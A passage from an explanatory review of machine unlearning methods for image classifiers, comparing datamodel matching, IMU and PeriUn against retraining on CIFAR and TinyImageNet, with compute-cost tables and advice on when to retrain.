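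The next table shows each method's accuracy after unlearning on CIFAR-10, using the settings that gave the method its best KLoM on the forget set.

| Forget set | Retraining | Continued training | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | DMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random photographs | 88.51% | 88.49% | 88.48% | 88.36% | 89.70% |
| 100 similar photographs | 88.51% | 88.48% | 88.07% | 81.99% | 89.86% |
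| Another 100 similar photographs | 88.43% | 88.49% | 88.30% | 81.62% | 89.93% |
| Two contrasting groups of 250 | 88.46% | 88.48% | 10.92% | 85.36% | 89.89% |

Most of the differences between unlearning methods don't show up when the forget set is chosen at random. When the forget set consisted of similar photographs, SCRUB lost up to 7 points of accuracy, and gradient ascent ruined the network in one case. Continued training kept the right accuracy but barely changed the network's outputs on the forget set.

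DMM's accuracy is more than a point above that of retraining, which is odd for a method that aims to match it. DM-Direct shows the same gain even when it removes only ten photographs, and subtracting ten coefficients should hardly affect accuracy. So some of the gap probably comes from a difference in the starting networks or the evaluation.

### How accurate the datamodels have to be

Self-influence is easier to estimate than a full datamodel, so Georgiev and colleagues tried subtracting only each photograph's own coefficient. This worked just as well for a random forget set, because random photographs rarely affect one another. It did worse for sets of similar photographs, especially on the hardest cases, and multiplying all the coefficients by a constant didn't fix it. Suppose someone deletes 20 similar photographs, and each one has a coefficient of 0.5 for its own margin and 0.1 for the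 margin of each of the others. Each margin should fall by 2.4, but subtracting only self-influence lowers it by 0.5.

The datamodels don't have to be very accurate, however. Georgiev and colleagues fitted them to between 1,000 and 40,000 networks. The LDS kept rising as they added networks, but KLoM after unlearning levelled off. They suggest this is because the LDS tests predictions for random halves of the data, whereas unlearning removes a small set of related points. A developer choosing an attribution method for DMM should therefore compare methods by KLoM after unlearning, since a higher LDS may not improve the unlearning.

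Getting the coefficients from TRAK took a thousandth of the computation. With those coefficients, DMM matched retraining less closely but still did significantly better than all the earlier methods.

### Whether the cost of datamodels counts

The comparison with retraining leaves out the compute needed to estimate the datamodels. For their main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data, which takes about as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. If this is counted, a developer with one forget set would do far better to retrain. Georgiev and colleagues reply that the developer only has to estimate the datamodels once, because they also work for new forget sets.

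How much that reply helps depends on the number of requests. Suppose each DMM run takes 5% of the computation of retraining, and training on half the data takes half as long. Each request then saves 95% of a retraining run.

| Source of the coefficients | Cost in full training runs | Requests needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 networks | 20,000 | About 21,000 |
| 20,000 networks | 10,000 | About 10,500 |
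| 1,000 networks | 500 | About 530 |
| TRAK | 10 | About 11 |

A developer who processes deletion requests in monthly batches would need 44 years to save as much computation as training 1,000 networks takes, but less than a year to save as much as TRAK takes. The dataset would also have to stay the same during that time. Most companies add data and train new versions of their classifiers, and the old coefficients don't apply to a network trained on different data.

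Estimating datamodels is easier to justify when speed matters more than total computation, since the developer can do it before any deletion request arrives and then respond quickly. It is also easier to justify for a research group that wants to test hundreds of forget sets on the same dataset. The regression-based version takes too much computation for an ordinary company with an image classifier, so the version with TRAK is the one to consider. The datamodel coefficients also come from networks that trained on the deleted photographs, so a company that deletes data for privacy has to decide what to do with the coefficients too.

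The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. It covers only classifiers with few classes. With a thousand classes, each photograph would need a thousand sets of coefficients, which Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge would take too much computation without further shortcuts.

### Repeated requests

Georgiev and colleagues tested only one deletion request at a time. They suggest running datamodel matching (DMM) again for each new request, but expect that many updates may change the network so much that the coefficients need recalibrating.

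Near-duplicates could cause trouble sooner. A near-duplicate in the training data lowers a photograph's coefficient because both supply the same information. If an earlier request removes the duplicate, the remaining photograph matters more but its stored coefficient stays the same, so deleting that photograph later would remove too little of its influence.

To stop errors from accumulating, a developer can start from the original network each time and delete the combined forget set from all requests so far. But this requires keeping the original network, which may violate a privacy request. Certified removal handles repeated requests better, since the developer can use its budget to determine when to retrain. SISA stays exact after any number of requests, although its shards shrink and its accuracy gradually falls.

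### Influence-guided unlearning

Some developers no longer have the retain set, perhaps because a contract required them to delete it. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, propose a version of gradient ascent for this case that needs only the forget set. It uses influence functions to decide how strongly to unlearn each point:

1. Using only the last layer's weights, estimate how much removing each point would raise the loss on the whole forget set.
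2. Ignore points with a negative estimate, and turn the others into weights that add up to one.
3. Take a gradient ascent step on the weighted loss, changing only the last layer.
4. Recompute the estimates as the network changes, and repeat.

The next table shows the results of removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten classes. NPO, a method developed for language models, adjusts each point's weight according to the network's confidence.

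| Method | Accuracy on the removed class | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00% | 99.98% | 94.41% | Not given |
| Gradient ascent | 0.48% | 75.89% | 72.43% | 29 s |
| NPO | 0.20% | 91.63% | 85.84% | 39 s |
| IMU | 0.18% | 98.93% | 93.38% | 58 s |

IMU did much less damage than plain gradient ascent, though part of the gain may come from changing only the last layer. When Fan, Liang and colleagues removed one class from a group of related classes in CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 63.75% with IMU and 74.05% with retraining.

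Removing a whole class is the easiest case for gradient ascent, because the developer knows in advance that accuracy on that class should be zero, and raising the loss a long way does little harm. In an ordinary deletion request, each point needs its own target loss. Influence weights determine how strongly to raise each point's loss, but not what its target should be. The earlier layers stay unchanged, so they keep any features they learned from the deleted class.

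A test on recognising the same person across different cameras is another reason for caution. Fan, Liang and colleagues used unlearning to remove one of the 751 people in the training data, then measured performance on people who weren't in it. IMU did better than the other unlearning methods, but average precision still fell from 68.50% to 55.85%. Retraining without that person would probably lower it far less.

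### Unlearning only the uncertain points

In *PeriUn* (2026), Yoo, Han and colleagues compared original and retrained networks and found that retraining mainly changed predictions on the photographs the original network was least confident about. To deal with missing targets, their method, PeriUn, ranks the forget set by the original network's confidence and passes only the least confident share to an existing unlearning method, leaving most of the easy points alone.

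The tests used random forget sets of 3,000 photographs. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' accuracy-based score, scaled here so that 100 is a perfect match with retraining. The "ascent and descent" method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

| Dataset and network | Ascent and descent | SalUn | SalUn with PeriUn | Share of the forget set unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
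| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.12 | 96.77 | 97.92 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 90.73 | 94.58 | 97.78 | 30% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 91.45 | 89.39 | 97.55 | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 73.48 | 74.01 | 96.05 | 50% |

These are very good scores for such a simple change, and SalUn with PeriUn beat every other method in the comparison. The gain fits the earlier finding that training on false labels does the most harm on photographs with low memorization scores. PeriUn barely helped plain gradient ascent.

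However, these scores depend on choosing the right share of the forget set to unlearn. On CIFAR-100, unlearning only 10% gave a score of 84.14, well below that of SalUn without PeriUn. A developer can't measure this score without a retrained network, so they would have to choose the share using practice forget sets, and it might not suit real requests.

Matching accuracy also left a gap in privacy, since the results of a membership inference attack differed from those for retraining by 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 12 in the other three cases. As with the influence filter in the previous section, the original network's extra confidence about the skipped photographs may let the attack identify them as training data. Yoo and colleagues did not report KLoM, so their results don't show how PeriUn compares with DMM.

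### When to retrain

A developer should retrain whenever they have the compute for a training run and the deletion request can wait for it. For a small image classifier that trains in minutes or hours, choosing, tuning and testing an unlearning method will usually take longer than the training runs it saves. Batching deletion requests makes retraining practical for many larger classifiers too.

Repairs also usually call for retraining, because the developer needs a retrained network to check the forget set anyway and can release that network if it passes. The exception is a backdoor or similar fault when some poisoned examples may still be in the data.

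If retraining for every request takes too much compute, the best alternative depends on what the developer can set up in advance. Certified removal suits a linear layer on a public network, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. SISA suits simple tasks with plenty of data per class and only a few requests at a time. For a single deep network, DMM with TRAK coefficients has the strongest evidence of matching retrained outputs, but the developer should first test it on forget sets similar to those they expect, including groups of similar images.

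With any fine-tuning method, it is sensible to schedule full retraining, for example every quarter or after a fixed number of deletions. The developer should retrain sooner if accuracy drops, if a request covers a large group of related points, or if someone needs a guarantee that the method can't give. Before replacing the old network, the developer can check the fine-tuning by comparing the old and retrained networks on the points deleted since the last full retraining.
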